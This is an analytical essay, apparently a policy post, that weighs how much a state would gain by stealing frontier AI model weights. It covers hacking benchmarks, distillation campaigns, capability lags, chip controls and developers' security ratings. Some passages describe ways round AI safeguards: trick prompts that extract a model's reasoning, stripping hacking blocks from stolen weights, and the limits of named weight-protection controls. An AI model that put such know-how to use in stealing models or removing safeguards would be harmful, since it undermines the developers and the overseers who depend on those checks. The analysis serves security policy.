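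The best evidence for the sceptics comes from the American consultancy Booz Allen, which set 18 models to break into a live network. Only Mythos finished. *Booz Allen ranked 18 AI models on hacking* (Constantin, 2026) reports that a cheap harness, the software that gives a model tools and organises its work, then closed the gap between Mythos and weaker models. A competent intelligence service can write a harness, so if a weaker model does nearly as well in a good one, a ranking of models without harnesses exaggerates what the state would gain by stealing the top model. The harness result may not extend to a network as hard as Zero Energy, though, which the older model never got into.

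Real attacks have so far shown a smaller effect from AI than the test scores suggest. In September, software makers were issuing patches at record rates, but nobody had yet observed a comparable rise in attacks (Martin, 2026, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*). By late November the NCSC had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks, but it said that none of the weaknesses involved were new and that the tools did not let attackers do anything a typical attacker could not do without them (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*).

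This supports the sceptics about ordinary attackers, but it is weaker evidence about a state with stolen weights. The NCSC was describing people who use cheap open models or illegally resold access, and defenders are least likely to notice a careful state operation.

The flood of patches also affects what a state can do without a model. Developers of the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs much of the internet, fixed more than a thousand flaws in a single month, according to *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026). Some of the flaws vendors are now fixing were probably in some government's secret stock. As that stock shrinks, a model that can find new flaws becomes more valuable to the government, even if it is no better than the government's own experts. But the remaining flaws will also be harder for both the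 model and the experts to find, so it isn't obvious whether the model becomes more valuable overall.

### Code-breaking

Cryptography is a harder test of what a model adds, because specialists have spent decades attacking the same systems. The NSA (2026), in its press release of 2 December, described the AI companies' discoveries, together with quantum computing, as a "significant threat" to systems that protect sensitive information. It also warned that some devices contain cryptography that is difficult or impossible to update after purchase. A joint statement the agency issued with two other bodies the same day denied any immediate and widespread threat. The two statements are compatible, because a weakness can be serious for equipment that will be in use for ten years even if it doesn't let anyone read messages immediately.

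In the joint statement, the NSA and its partners linked the warning to frontier models' ability to solve unsolved problems in mathematics. The accompanying guidance tells operators of sensitive networks to remove several widely used encryption methods, but Matishak and Martin noted that it does not describe those methods as broken or weakened.

On 5 December, Anthropic (2026) published a joint statement with OpenAI that gave more detail. Researchers at the two companies had separately found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics and have always existed. They do not affect the American government's new post-quantum standards, which rest on different mathematics. The companies are withholding their methods, have restricted access to the findings and have tightened security around their most capable models. They also plan to finish moving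 their systems to the new standards in the first half of 2027, several years earlier than intended.

*The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that the companies have not cracked encryption but believe they plausibly could with enough computing power. It also reports that the administration asked them to pause this work, and that one fear among intelligence officials was that China could steal it.

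These discoveries are better evidence that models would help a state than any score on a hacking test. Researchers outside government had apparently missed the weaknesses, and a tool that finds what a whole field has missed would help expert teams as well as novices. The companies are also acting on the findings at their own expense, by bringing forward a large migration.

Outsiders cannot tell whether government codebreakers already knew about the weaknesses, because agencies like the NSA do not publish their best results. The NSA's urgency has two possible explanations. The discoveries may have been new to the agency, in which case an unreleased model adds something even to a first-rate service. Or the NSA may have known of similar weaknesses and become alarmed because others could now find them, in which case the gain goes to services with fewer or weaker mathematicians. This is hard to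 check because, as Soghoian understood it in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (2026), those who know the details are sworn to secrecy.

The companies have also not disclosed how much of the work the models did. An earlier case gives a rough idea. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) presented two attacks that researchers had developed with Mythos Preview. One significantly weakened HAWK, a digital signature scheme designed to resist attacks by quantum computers. The other was a new attack on a simplified version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its type. Neither affected production systems. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic says its Mythos model found vulnerabilities in cryptographic algorithms*, each attack cost roughly $100,000 to develop, and the humans mostly managed the project, wrote simple prompts and checked the results.

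Any state could afford $100,000, but turning the newer weaknesses into a practical break might cost far more if "enough computing power" means a large share of a leading developer's chips. In that case, a thief with few chips would have to wait a long time for a stolen model to break a cipher, even if the model could do it in principle.

### AI research

Aschenbrenner's argument for decisiveness depends on a model that speeds up AI research. A developer could test this by comparing how fast its own researchers work with and without the model. Because the leading developers employ some of the world's best AI researchers, a large gain there would show more clearly than the hacking tests that the model helps experts as well as novices. It would also be strong evidence against the 2024 prediction, since a state programme would presumably want the same help.

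Even a large gain inside a developer would not show how much a state would gain from stealing the model. The developer's researchers also have the company's chips, code, data and staff, while a thief gets only the weights. If the gain was measured only on tasks where a computer can easily check success, progress on vaguer problems might be slower.

A state's researchers also already have AI help. If, for illustration, their current models make them 1.5 times as fast as they would be without AI, and the stolen model would make them 1.8 times as fast, the theft would speed them up by 20%. That would still be worth having, but it is much less than the 80% they would gain if they had no AI already.

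### Biological weapons

Anthropic's and OpenAI's rules distinguish between helping novices and helping experts. From March 2025, Anthropic's policy had one threshold for models that significantly help people with basic technical training make weapons of mass destruction, and a higher one for models that substantially help "moderately resourced state programs" with expert teams. OpenAI's framework separates helping novices create known threats from helping experts develop new ones.

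When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it could no longer rule out that the model gave significant help to people with basic training, so it applied its ASL-3 safeguards. It also concluded that the model did not need the stronger safeguards attached to the higher threshold. So a model can raise concern at the lower threshold without reaching the higher one.

That conclusion is now more than a year and a half old, and models have improved greatly since, so it is weak evidence about the models of December 2026. Tests of this kind also have a limit that will remain as models improve. A developer can recruit biologists but not a secret state weapons programme, and it does not know what such a programme has already worked out. It can estimate how much a model helps a skilled civilian team, but the gain for a state could be smaller, because the programme already has the knowledge, or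 larger, because it has the laboratories to act on good advice.

### Scale instead of skill

Advocates of protection argue that even if no model beats a state's best people, a stolen one would still be useful because it can run as thousands of copies and most states are short of skilled staff. This is consistent with the NCSC's forecast in *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026). The agency expects AI to increase the speed, scale and efficiency of hostile actors but leave their goals largely unchanged.

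An example with invented numbers shows when the reply succeeds. Suppose a large state has 5,000 skilled operators and a small one has 50, and each operator attacks ten networks a year and gets into three. Both states have enough chips to run 1,000 copies of a model, and each copy makes one attempt a day, so each state makes 365,000 attempts a year. At the $168 median from the Zero Energy test, those attempts would cost each state about $61 million. Real networks vary and some have defenders, so suppose the stolen model succeeds in 2% of attempts and a weaker model the state already has succeeds in 1%.

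A state gains little from a break-in until someone works out what to do with it. Suppose the large state's analysts can use 20,000 break-ins a year and the small state's analysts can use 500.

| Illustrative figures, per year | Large state | Small state |
|---|---|---|
| Break-ins by human operators | 15,000 | 150 |
| Added by the weaker model | 3,650 | 3,650 |
| Added by the stolen model instead | 7,300 | 7,300 |
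| Useful break-ins before and after the theft, limited by analysts | 18,650 → 20,000 (+7%) | 500 → 500 (no change) |
| The same, if AI also does the analysis | 18,650 → 22,300 (+20%) | 3,800 → 7,450 (+96%) |

Stealing the model adds nothing until AI can also take over the analysis, because the weaker model would have given the small state the same 500 useful break-ins. Advocates usually compare the stolen model with having no model, and by that comparison it more than triples useful break-ins, from 150 to 500, even with the shortage of analysts. The value of scale therefore depends heavily on what other models the state can run on its chips, and on whether a shortage of people still limits a later stage of the operation.

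The table also assumes that all networks are equally valuable and that each attempt is independent of the others, and neither assumption holds for a hardened target. GPT-5.6 Sol failed at Zero Energy on every attempt, and a thousand more copies might have failed in the same way. Against such targets, the weaker model's success rate could be close to zero and the stolen model's close to one, which would make the uplift over the weaker model nearly as large as possible. The argument from scale is therefore good for the many badly defended networks, where cheap models already do well, but for well-defended networks the argument for theft has to rest on skill.

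Launching thousands of attacks at once is also risky for a state that values secrecy, because the attacks are easy to notice and each one a defender catches may expose the flaw that all the others depend on.

The states that would gain most from additional hacking labor are mostly not the ones best able to steal a model's weights. A small intelligence service could use a model to multiply its output, but it would struggle to carry out the theft and may not have the chips to run the model. China could carry out the theft, but it already has a very large hacking workforce. Cryptography and AI research give China stronger reasons to steal a model than routine hacking does, because progress in both fields depends on a few exceptional people, whom a government cannot hire by the thousand.

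## How long stolen weights would keep a state ahead

The thief's lead ends when the state would have had an equally good model anyway. For a model stolen on the day of its release, it is

$$T = L - s$$

Here $L$ is the state's lag, the number of months after the release it would have needed to match the model by training, distilling or downloading one. The setup time $s$ is how long the state needs to get the stolen copy running, including finding enough chips and adapting the software to them. If setup takes a month, a state six months behind gains five months from the theft, and a state one month behind gains nothing.

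The lead also depends on when the theft happens. If the thief takes the weights $u$ months before release, then $T = L + u - s$, where $u$ is negative for a theft after release. The state that is six months behind would get a lead of eight months by stealing the model three months before release, and a lead of one month by stealing it four months after.

### What the published lags measure

Estimates of the lag come from several kinds of source. Covino and Delaney cited experts' estimates in The Cipher Brief. Nickel and Miller's *‘It’s a hurricane warning’* (2026), in Politico, reported on how soon China could have a model that hacks as well as Mythos. CAISI (2026), the American government's AI testing centre, evaluated the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro. AISI, the British institute that built Zero Energy, published *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* Epoch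 AI's *Open-weight models* collects its comparisons of these models with closed ones, whose developers do not release the weights.

| Date | Source | Comparison | Lag in months | Lead if setup takes one month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | The Cipher Brief | Chinese and American AI | 7–10 | 6–9 |
| May 2026 | CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro and the frontier | about 8 | about 7 |
| May 2026 | Epoch AI | Open-weight and closed models, overall | 4 on average | 3 |
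| June 2026 | Nickel and Miller | China and Mythos-like hacking | at most 6–12 | at most 5–11 |
| July 2026 | AISI | Open-weight and closed models, hacking | 4–7 | 3–6 |
| October 2026 | Epoch AI | Open-weight and closed models, hacking | 6–7 | 5–6 |

The newest measurement therefore implies that stolen weights would give a state a lead of five or six months in hacking. That lead may soon grow. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, put the possible gap at up to nine months, which would give a thief a lead of up to eight months.

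Four of the six figures describe open-weight models, so those four are a good guide to the lag of a state that has no strong AI companies and would have to use models that others release. China's lag could be shorter, because its companies may have better models than the ones they release.

The measured lag can depend as much on the choice of tests as on the date. *How far behind are open models?* used results from 17 benchmarks and found open models roughly 8–10 months behind on private tests, whose questions are secret, but only 4–6 months behind on public ones. Developers can train for a public test, even unintentionally, so the longer lag is probably closer to the one a state would see on its own problems.

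Followers also catch up faster in some skills than in others, which a single figure for the gap doesn't show. In July 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, which beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in tests of front-end coding, the programming of what a website's visitors see. According to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026), American officials and AI leaders had until then been reassured by estimates that China was 6 to 12 months behind.

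But K3 was much weaker at hacking. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that K3 never ran its own code on the target in 41 attempts to exploit known flaws, while the best American models succeeded in 20 of 41 on average. K3 completed The Last Ones, a simulated network which no model had beaten until Mythos Preview did in April, in one of ten attempts, while the two best closed models completed it in six and seven. So an open-weight model could beat this network about three months after the first closed model, but not reliably.

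AISI had cautioned that its estimate of 4–7 months did not predict whether open models would match the recent jumps by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. The estimate came from comparing open models with older closed ones, and a large jump could take longer to copy. But Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported in June that China and Japan had narrowed the gap faster than intelligence agencies had anticipated.

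### Waiting instead of stealing

Sceptics of strong protection argue that a state has little reason to steal what it can soon download. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, described a young man in Addis Ababa who broke into at least 14 companies with the help of Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, often giving the models only vague instructions. Uren thought the man could now do the same with Qwen 3.6, an open-weight model, running on his own computer. He called keeping dangerous models from bad actors "an unwinnable battle" and wanted governments to prepare for a world in which everyone has a model as good as Mythos 5.

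Uren argued against relying on guardrails and export bans, but his reasoning also applies to weight security. If a hostile state will have the ability in six months whatever the developer does, SL5 can delay that state by six months at most.

Uren's example supports this best for ordinary hacking. But he also noted that an open-weight model from January was worse than its closed rivals at finding and exploiting flaws. Those are the skills a state with thousands of hackers would want a better model for, and K3's results suggest that they spread more slowly than coding skills.

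### How much distillation already transfers

Distillation could shorten the wait. RAND's experts were unsure in 2024 whether it would work, but two years later the NSA, CISA and FBI accused six Chinese companies of doing it on a large scale, probably with their government's knowledge. *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) says that DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI had extracted billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024, using resold access to get around regional bans. According to the agencies, Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Fable 5 to train K3. Fable 5 came out in June and K3 in mid-July, so the copying must have begun almost immediately.

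Distillation has also become more than imitation of a stronger model's answers. CNAS's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from an American think tank, describes four uses of the stronger model:

- It writes new training examples.
- It reveals the step-by-step reasoning behind its answers, sometimes only after a trick prompt.
- It removes errors and duplicates from the copier's existing data.
- It grades the new model's attempts at hard problems, so that training can reward the good ones.

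The best weight security in the world would not stop any of them.

CNAS also gave an idea of the volume. Anthropic traced more than 16 million exchanges to DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, which one researcher converted to 150–400 billion tokens. Divided equally, that would give each company 50–133 billion, or about 8 to 21 times the estimated size of the set of worked examples used for DeepSeek's R1 model. (CNAS called this a difference of "orders of magnitude", but it is closer to one.)

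It is much harder to say how far all this text advanced the Chinese models. The NSA, CISA and FBI inferred from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns that distillation was the "core" of the companies' strategy, but this is evidence of the companies' effort rather than of how much they gained. Some details of the advisory are also puzzling. It dates R1 to early 2025 but lists GPT-5, which came out that August, among the models that DeepSeek distilled to train R1 and V3. The agencies may have meant later versions of R1 and V3.

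CNAS was more open about the uncertainty. Measuring the effect properly would require training the same Chinese model twice, with and without the distilled data, which would cost hundreds of millions of dollars and require data that outsiders don't have. CNAS argued instead that the companies would be making a "remarkable strategic error" if distillation were not worthwhile. This is reasonable, but distillation costs little compared with training, so it could be worthwhile for a company even if it saved only a few weeks.

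Fedasiuk (2026), in *How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI*, thought many people in Washington overrate distillation. He is a former State Department adviser and favours sanctions on the companies involved, but he credited R1's efficiency mainly to a change in how DeepSeek used reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results. He also thought Moonshot's work on swarms of cooperating agents was its own. He concluded that stopping distillation would "slow, not stop" China's progress.

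Events in November gave some support to both sides. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports that Z.AI missed the planned release date for its next flagship model, GLM-5.5, and that one person familiar with the matter partly blamed better defences against distillation. If that is right, Z.AI relied on distillation enough that restricting it delayed the model. But the company released a smaller model, GLM-5.4, the same month, so it was still making progress.

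Distillation also depends on what the developer lets customers see. The Decoder took K3's poor hacking results as support for the allegation that Moonshot had copied Fable. This fits with how Anthropic sells the model. Fable 5 blocks many hacking requests, so a company that copies its answers gets few examples of the skill. A thief with the weights could remove those blocks. Distillation is therefore a good substitute for theft in coding but a poor one for abilities that developers withhold, including some that a state would most want.

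### Why "only months" can be misleading

The sceptics' conclusion that SL5 gains only months is roughly right for a single theft, but it understates the loss if the thief can come back. Suppose a state that would always be six months behind on its own has lasting access to a developer's systems and copies every new model on the day of its release. If it needs one month to set up each model, it is never more than a month behind. Protection would then preserve the other five months of the developer's lead for as long as it works. The best developers are only a few months ahead of their followers, so losing those months is significant to anyone who considers that lead important.

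The lead's importance depends on what a state can do with it. Two uses could give a state a benefit that lasts after its rivals catch up.

One is AI research. If the stolen model makes a state's research $r$ times as fast as the models it already has, the state gains about $T(r-1)$ months of extra progress during a lead of $T$ months. With a five-month lead and a 20% speed-up, as in the previous section's example, the gain is one month. A state that had been six months behind would still be five months behind. With $r = 2$, it would gain five months and end up one month behind.

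In August 2026, Anthropic said that AI was making the company's research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga (2026). It had become less confident of this because the models were nearing the maximum scores on its most concrete tests. A thief without Anthropic's code, data and staff would gain less from the same model. So for the models of last summer, five months of use would probably have saved a state much less than five months of research. A model that does most of the research itself could save a state much more time, which is why CNAS wanted action before AI reached that point.

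The other lasting benefit is a stock of unknown software flaws. A flaw found during the lead remains useful after the lead ends, until somebody else finds it and users install the fix. Defenders with the same model can look for the same flaws, and AISI describes the gap between closed and open models as their time to prepare. A theft shortens that time. If attackers would normally get the ability after six months and a thief gets it after one, defenders lose five months of preparation against that thief, which equals $T$.

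The lead from stolen weights matters most just after a large jump in ability. A state that had stolen Mythos in April, when only selected organisations had access to it, could have searched those organisations' software for flaws before they had fixed most of them.

Even so, attackers don't need the best model for every flaw. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model, had turned security fixes for Firefox into working attacks for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. The developers had published these fixes but not yet delivered them to users. Without stealing anything, a state can therefore exploit many flaws that others have found. The stolen model's advantage over open-weight models is in flaws that nobody else knows about.

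### Models that outsiders cannot query

Outsiders can't distill a model that its developer keeps internal, because distillation requires the model's answers. In August 2026, Anthropic revealed that it had such a model, more capable than Mythos 5 (SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026)). For an internal model, $u$ in the formula is positive. If a developer uses a model for four months before selling it, and rivals need another six to catch up, a thief who takes it at the start gets a lead of nine months instead of five. Most published lags are measured from public release, so they leave out the period of internal use.

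Keeping a model unreleased does not fully protect it from distillation. In April 2026, contractors at companies that label data for Anthropic obtained a key to several of its models and could use Mythos Preview for about two weeks. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's reading of the company's document, notes that nobody accessed any weights and that Anthropic cut off the access within 90 minutes of learning of it. But two weeks might be enough for a serious attempt at copying, because Anthropic's definition of a successful distillation attack requires only about 10,000 transcripts and a real improvement in the copier's model.

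A state can also learn much about a restricted model from a released version of it. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 have identical weights but differ in what their filters block, so a state that distils Fable 5 is learning from the same model as Mythos 5, except in the blocked subjects. The argument that distillation can't replace theft is therefore strongest for a model with no public version.

### Fewer other routes, more reason to steal

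According to the blogger's summary of Anthropic's August report, tighter checks on customers and better defences against distillation make it harder to use a model without its safeguards, which makes stealing the weights comparatively more attractive. If distillation is part of how a state catches up, blocking it also lengthens the lag, and under the formula each extra month of lag adds a month to the thief's lead.

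Developers and the American government closed several routes in 2026. Nickel and Miller reported that China asked Anthropic in April to let it try Mythos, and that Anthropic refused. Anthropic also replaces parts of Fable 5's visible reasoning with shorter paraphrases, so that models trained on it gain less. When the company tested this by training other models on the paraphrased transcripts, they gained clearly less in coding and hacking, though the results in biology were mixed (*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*). Anthropic described this defence as "not yet highly robust". By November, The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future as U.S. Tightens Access to Chips* was reporting an aggressive clampdown on methods that Chinese developers had long relied on.

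If these measures lengthen China's lag from six months to the nine that Ahmed mentions, the lead from a theft on release day rises from five months to eight. That would make theft more valuable, but it doesn't show that any government has changed its plans, and a state that already wanted the weights as much as it could would not try harder. The longer lead does weaken the sceptics' case in one respect, because they can't count on distillation as a substitute for theft if developers are succeeding in preventing it.

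Defences against distillation give spies more reason to steal a model's weights, so a developer should expect them to increase the demands on its weight security. The added risk of theft is not a good reason to leave distillation unchecked, because distillation already gives away part of what a thief would take, and to more companies.

### Chips limit what a thief can do

Stolen weights are useless without chips to run them on, and the United States has recently made it harder for Chinese companies to use advanced American chips. Since 19 November 2026, a Commerce Department rule has required licences for giving these companies large amounts of computing power from such chips in data centres abroad. They had used those centres to run Nvidia's processors without importing them. The Business Times reports that Moonshot normally releases a major model every six months, and expects to take a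 year or more if it loses all access to overseas computing.

A shortage of chips slows a state's own training and lengthens its lag. This makes stolen weights more valuable to it, because running a single copy of a finished model takes far less computing power than training one. But the shortage also limits how many copies the state can run, which makes the theft less valuable.

For illustration, suppose that a shortage halves the number of copies, and with it the harm the state can do each month, while its lag grows from 6 months to 12. The lead from a theft rises from 5 months to 11. Half the monthly harm for 11 months is equivalent to the full harm for 5.5 months, compared with 5 before the shortage. So the total value of the theft hardly changes, although the state is much worse off without it. (Moonshot's forecast concerns the interval between its own releases, so a doubling there needn't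 double China's lag.)

How much a shortage of chips would limit the state also depends on the task. At the median cost of $168 for taking over a hardened test network, a few chips would be enough for a hacking campaign against chosen targets. Trying to automate AI research would take a great many, both to run copies of the model and to run their experiments. A government could probably take enough chips for hacking from its own companies easily, but automated research would compete directly with those companies' work. Chip controls therefore protect much better against a stolen model helping China overtake American developers than against one helping Chinese spies.

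### Know-how that outlasts the model

The methods used to build a model can remain valuable after the model itself is obsolete. According to RAND's 2026 study of algorithmic insights, stolen weights give a thief an ability it can use immediately, while a stolen insight helps it build several generations of its own models. RAND's example is training a language model on people's ratings of its answers. A thief who stole that idea before its publication would have had no model to use, but could have improved every model they trained from then on.

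RAND also reports that between 2012 and 2023, better methods halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months, roughly a threefold gain each year. If that rate still holds, a state a year behind in its methods needs about three times as many chips to train the same model, so stealing a year's worth of insights would help its training as much as tripling its chip supply. Aschenbrenner estimates that a leading developer's secrets could be worth 10 to 100 times more computing power. At the same rate, that would equal about two to four years of progress, which seems high now that the measured lags are under a year.

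DeepSeek, a common example of clever methods making up for a lack of chips, reduced its need for chips by less than its well-known figure of $5.6 million suggests. RAND cites public reports that its V3 and R1 models competed with leading American ones after training on about a tenth of the computing power. But the $5.6 million covers only the final training run, and analysts have put the company's total spending on servers at around $1.6 billion. The NSA, CISA and FBI add that the $5.6 million also leaves out the true cost of the data DeepSeek got by distillation.

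According to RAND, some insights keep their value for only weeks before someone else discovers them or something better replaces them, while others could remain exclusive for years. A state also needs chips, data and skilled engineers to make use of an insight. China has the engineers and many of the chips. A small state would do better to steal the weights, or to sell the insight to somebody who can use it.

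Leaked insights make securing the weights less worthwhile, because they help the thief's country train better models sooner, which shrinks its lag and makes the weights less valuable to steal. A developer that guarded its weights at SL5 but let its methods leak could spend a great deal to protect a lead that was disappearing anyway. Such leaks are difficult to prevent, since the experts at RAND's workshop considered the human routes, such as careless conversation, highly feasible even for amateurs. Protecting only the insights would not work either, because stolen weights reveal some of the methods behind them.

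## Whether states are trying to steal weights and could succeed

In the inequality from the first section, $p_0$ is the chance of theft at today's level of security. For one state over one year, it splits into two factors:

$$p_0 = a \cdot s$$

Here $a$ is the chance that the state makes a serious attempt, and $s$ is the chance that the attempt succeeds. If $a$ is 50% and $s$ is 40%, the chance of theft is 20%. If three such states act independently, the chance that at least one gets the weights is 1 − 0.8³, or about 49%.

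Reports of poor security describe vulnerability, which is evidence about $s$. Intent, meaning a government's wish to have the weights, makes $a$ larger but doesn't guarantee an attempt, because the government may have easier ways to get what it wants. An attempt may also go unnoticed. There is less evidence of intent and attempts than of vulnerability, but much of the commentary infers theft from vulnerability alone.

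### The ratings of OpenAI and Anthropic

On 4 December 2026, the Financial Times reported that security reviews had found OpenAI and Anthropic highly vulnerable to Chinese and other state hackers. According to Faisal, two people familiar with the matter placed both companies at or just below SL3, the level at which a developer can probably keep out criminal gangs but not states. EconoTimes' *Anthropic and OpenAI Systems Highly Vulnerable to Nation-State Hackers, FT Reports* (2026) gives the same rating, while Mehta, in *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*, puts both below SL3. The difference hardly matters for state attacks, because under either rating both companies are at least one level short of the security needed to stop them, but it is important for crime, since a developer below SL3 might lose its weights to a ransomware gang.

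Two former officials spoke on the record. Brianna Rosen, who worked at the White House National Security Council and has studied both companies' security practices, said the companies were "not even fully at Rand SL-3". Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser, said their spending on cybersecurity did not match what they say about the risks of AI. She thought they could do much more and that the government should make them do it. Her criticism is about effort, so it adds little evidence about how hard the weights are to steal. Reuters could not independently verify the Financial Times' report.

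Anthropic objected that RAND had made the assessments without access to the company's internal systems. This is a good reason to doubt that the ratings are precise. An outsider could rate the company too low by missing a secret defence, or too high by missing a forgotten second copy of the weights. But the objection does little to weaken the main finding, because Anthropic concedes in its own risk reports that it is not ready for an attack by a determined state.

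An SL3 rating also doesn't establish how likely a state would be to succeed. A system falls short of SL4 if it can't "likely" thwart most standard state operations, and that would be true whether such an operation had a 45% or a 95% chance of success. So the rating alone doesn't support calling a system "highly vulnerable".

### Anthropic's account of its own defences

In an appendix to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, the company writes that its ASL-3 protections for model weights are meant to stop cybercriminals, politically motivated hackers and corporate spies, but not sophisticated insiders or states that combine several new zero-days in one attack. It adds that no frontier developer, itself included, currently meets the bar for stopping those insiders and states.

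Anthropic's claim about itself is strong evidence, since it knows its own systems and gains little by admitting a weakness. Its claim about other developers is weaker evidence, because it cannot inspect their systems and its own weakness looks less bad if everyone shares it.

In 2024, Anthropic excluded targeted state programmes because it expected its models to add little to their abilities. The February edition of its *Risk Report* (2026) instead explained leaving these attackers out by saying that stopping them "requires security investments beyond what we've currently achieved".

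Anthropic's stated goal excludes "sophisticated insiders", defined as insiders who have lasting access to systems that process the weights or who can request temporary access. That includes even an ordinary engineer with the right permissions and no training in espionage. RAND's SL3 is supposed to cover insiders, so Anthropic's goal falls short of SL3 in at least this respect. Outsiders can verify this gap, which fits Rosen's claim that the company is not fully at SL3, although Anthropic's actual defences could be better than its goal.

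A state doesn't need a new zero-day to steal weights if it can recruit or blackmail an engineer who has access to them, or get its own candidate hired.

Anthropic publishes ten controls that protect the weights. They address different kinds of attack:

| Kind of attack | Anthropic's published controls |
|---|---|
| Using stolen passwords or login sessions | Physical security keys for logging in; access only from approved devices; a fresh login every hour for powerful cloud accounts; rejection of sensitive requests from unapproved networks |
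| Running malicious software on staff computers | Only programs approved in advance can run |
| Acting alone as an insider, or through one hijacked account | A second employee must approve access to the weights |
| Moving from a less sensitive system to a more sensitive one | Separation between parts of the network |
| Copying the weights out | Limits on the speed of outgoing data; blocks on storing weights outside approved locations |
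| Staying unnoticed | Central logs with automatic alerts for unusual activity |

These are sensible measures, and four of the ten deal with stolen logins, which are useful to both criminals and spies. The limit on outgoing data is the most specific to AI. If the weights took up three terabytes and the limit were 60 gigabytes a day (both invented figures), copying them out over the network would take 50 days. A standard state operation can last a year, so that delay is a problem for the thief only if the company is watching closely enough to notice the copying.

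The August report lists the same ten controls as the February one, although Anthropic introduced its much more capable Mythos models in between. The company may have strengthened every control without announcing it. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* notes that the company redacted caveats on six of the ten controls without identifying which six, so outsiders can't tell whether the controls improved or how well they work. Anthropic has a good reason to keep the caveats secret, since they would show attackers where to look.

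Anthropic expects protecting its weights to get harder, because it is adding computing power from several providers whose security is uneven and it thinks models are improving faster than defences. According to the February report, customers could already use Opus 4.6 through Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's clouds as well as directly from Anthropic. Each of those services presumably needs its own copies of the weights, and a thief would need to reach only the least protected copy.

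An internal model can stay in fewer places, which should make it easier to guard, but it may also be more valuable. Zvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, considered it "no good" that states were still out of scope and thought the theft of Model 2, the unreleased model that Anthropic revealed in August, would be extremely bad. That judgement depends on how far ahead Model 2 is. Anthropic called it only somewhat more capable than Mythos 5, though Zvi suspected that its advantage in research was larger than the general scores indicate.

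### Break-ins by people with far fewer resources

If a small team can get into a frontier developer, a state presumably can too. CBS News' *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model* describes one such team, from Hacktron, a security firm in India. Harjas (2026) writes in *The frontier labs are about to hand superintelligence to China* that the firm broke into OpenAI in July by taking control of two employees' accounts. A news report that Harjas links to adds that the researchers reached OpenAI's internal code and proposed a harmless change to it to prove they had access.

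On RAND's scale, three people with a commercial AI model have fewer resources than the criminal gangs SL3 is meant to stop. The break-in therefore suggests that OpenAI's outer defences are weak and that its algorithmic insights, many of which are in the code, are poorly protected.

The break-in is weaker evidence about the weights than about source code. A developer can let thousands of employees see code while allowing very few of them to copy a model, and the accounts of the break-in do not describe Hacktron getting near the weights. Harjas concluded that hackers working for a state would "easily" steal the companies' secrets. That is a reasonable inference for source code, but for weights it assumes that the defences around them are about as weak as the ones Hacktron got past, which Hacktron did not test.

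In TIME's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says*, researchers warned that spies could steal or monitor models in today's leading data centres, and that cheap attacks could disable a centre for months. They thought centres under construction, including those of OpenAI's Stargate project, were probably vulnerable too. Edouard Harris, one of the researchers, feared that owners could not upgrade dozens of these sites to the necessary security later.

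The public version of that study is redacted, so outsiders cannot check the details. But the warning concerns a part of security that Anthropic's published list barely covers. None of the ten controls is about guarding a building or checking the hardware inside it, although the company says it considers physical attacks, and in October it added the physical security of data centres to its goals.

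### What states appear to want

The evidence that governments intend to steal weights is mostly indirect, because they don't announce such plans. Part of it comes from distillation. DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax used around 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect the 16 million exchanges that Anthropic traced to them, according to Digital Watch's *Anthropic uncovers large-scale AI model theft operations*. The companies put considerable effort into getting part of what the weights would have given them in full.

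These companies want better products, though, and American agencies claim only that the Chinese government probably knew. A government can tolerate copying by its companies without having decided to send spies to steal the weights. Still, the campaigns strongly suggest that some people in China want American models, and that respect for the developers' rules isn't what holds them back.

State hackers' misuse of AI models is weaker evidence that states intend to steal weights. Fox Business' *Chinese hackers weaponize Anthropic's AI in first autonomous cyberattack targeting global organizations* reports that major technology firms were among the targets of a Chinese state-sponsored group that used Anthropic's models to carry out attacks in 2025. However, the group was not targeting Anthropic's model itself.

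Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report September 2026* (2026) describes more cases of people abusing AI between December 2025 and August 2026. Hackers who can do what they need through a false account have less reason to want their own copy of the model, at least until the developer closes the account or blocks the requests they care most about.

The costs provide a better argument for intent. A standard state operation costs up to $10 million in RAND's scheme. If it had a 25% chance of obtaining the weights, it would pay for itself on average if the weights were worth more than $40 million to the state:

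$$\frac{\$10\text{ million}}{0.25} = \$40\text{ million}$$

That is about half of what GPT-4 reportedly cost to train, and the leading cyber powers run so many standard operations that adding one would take little away from the others. At least one of them has very likely made a frontier developer a target by now.

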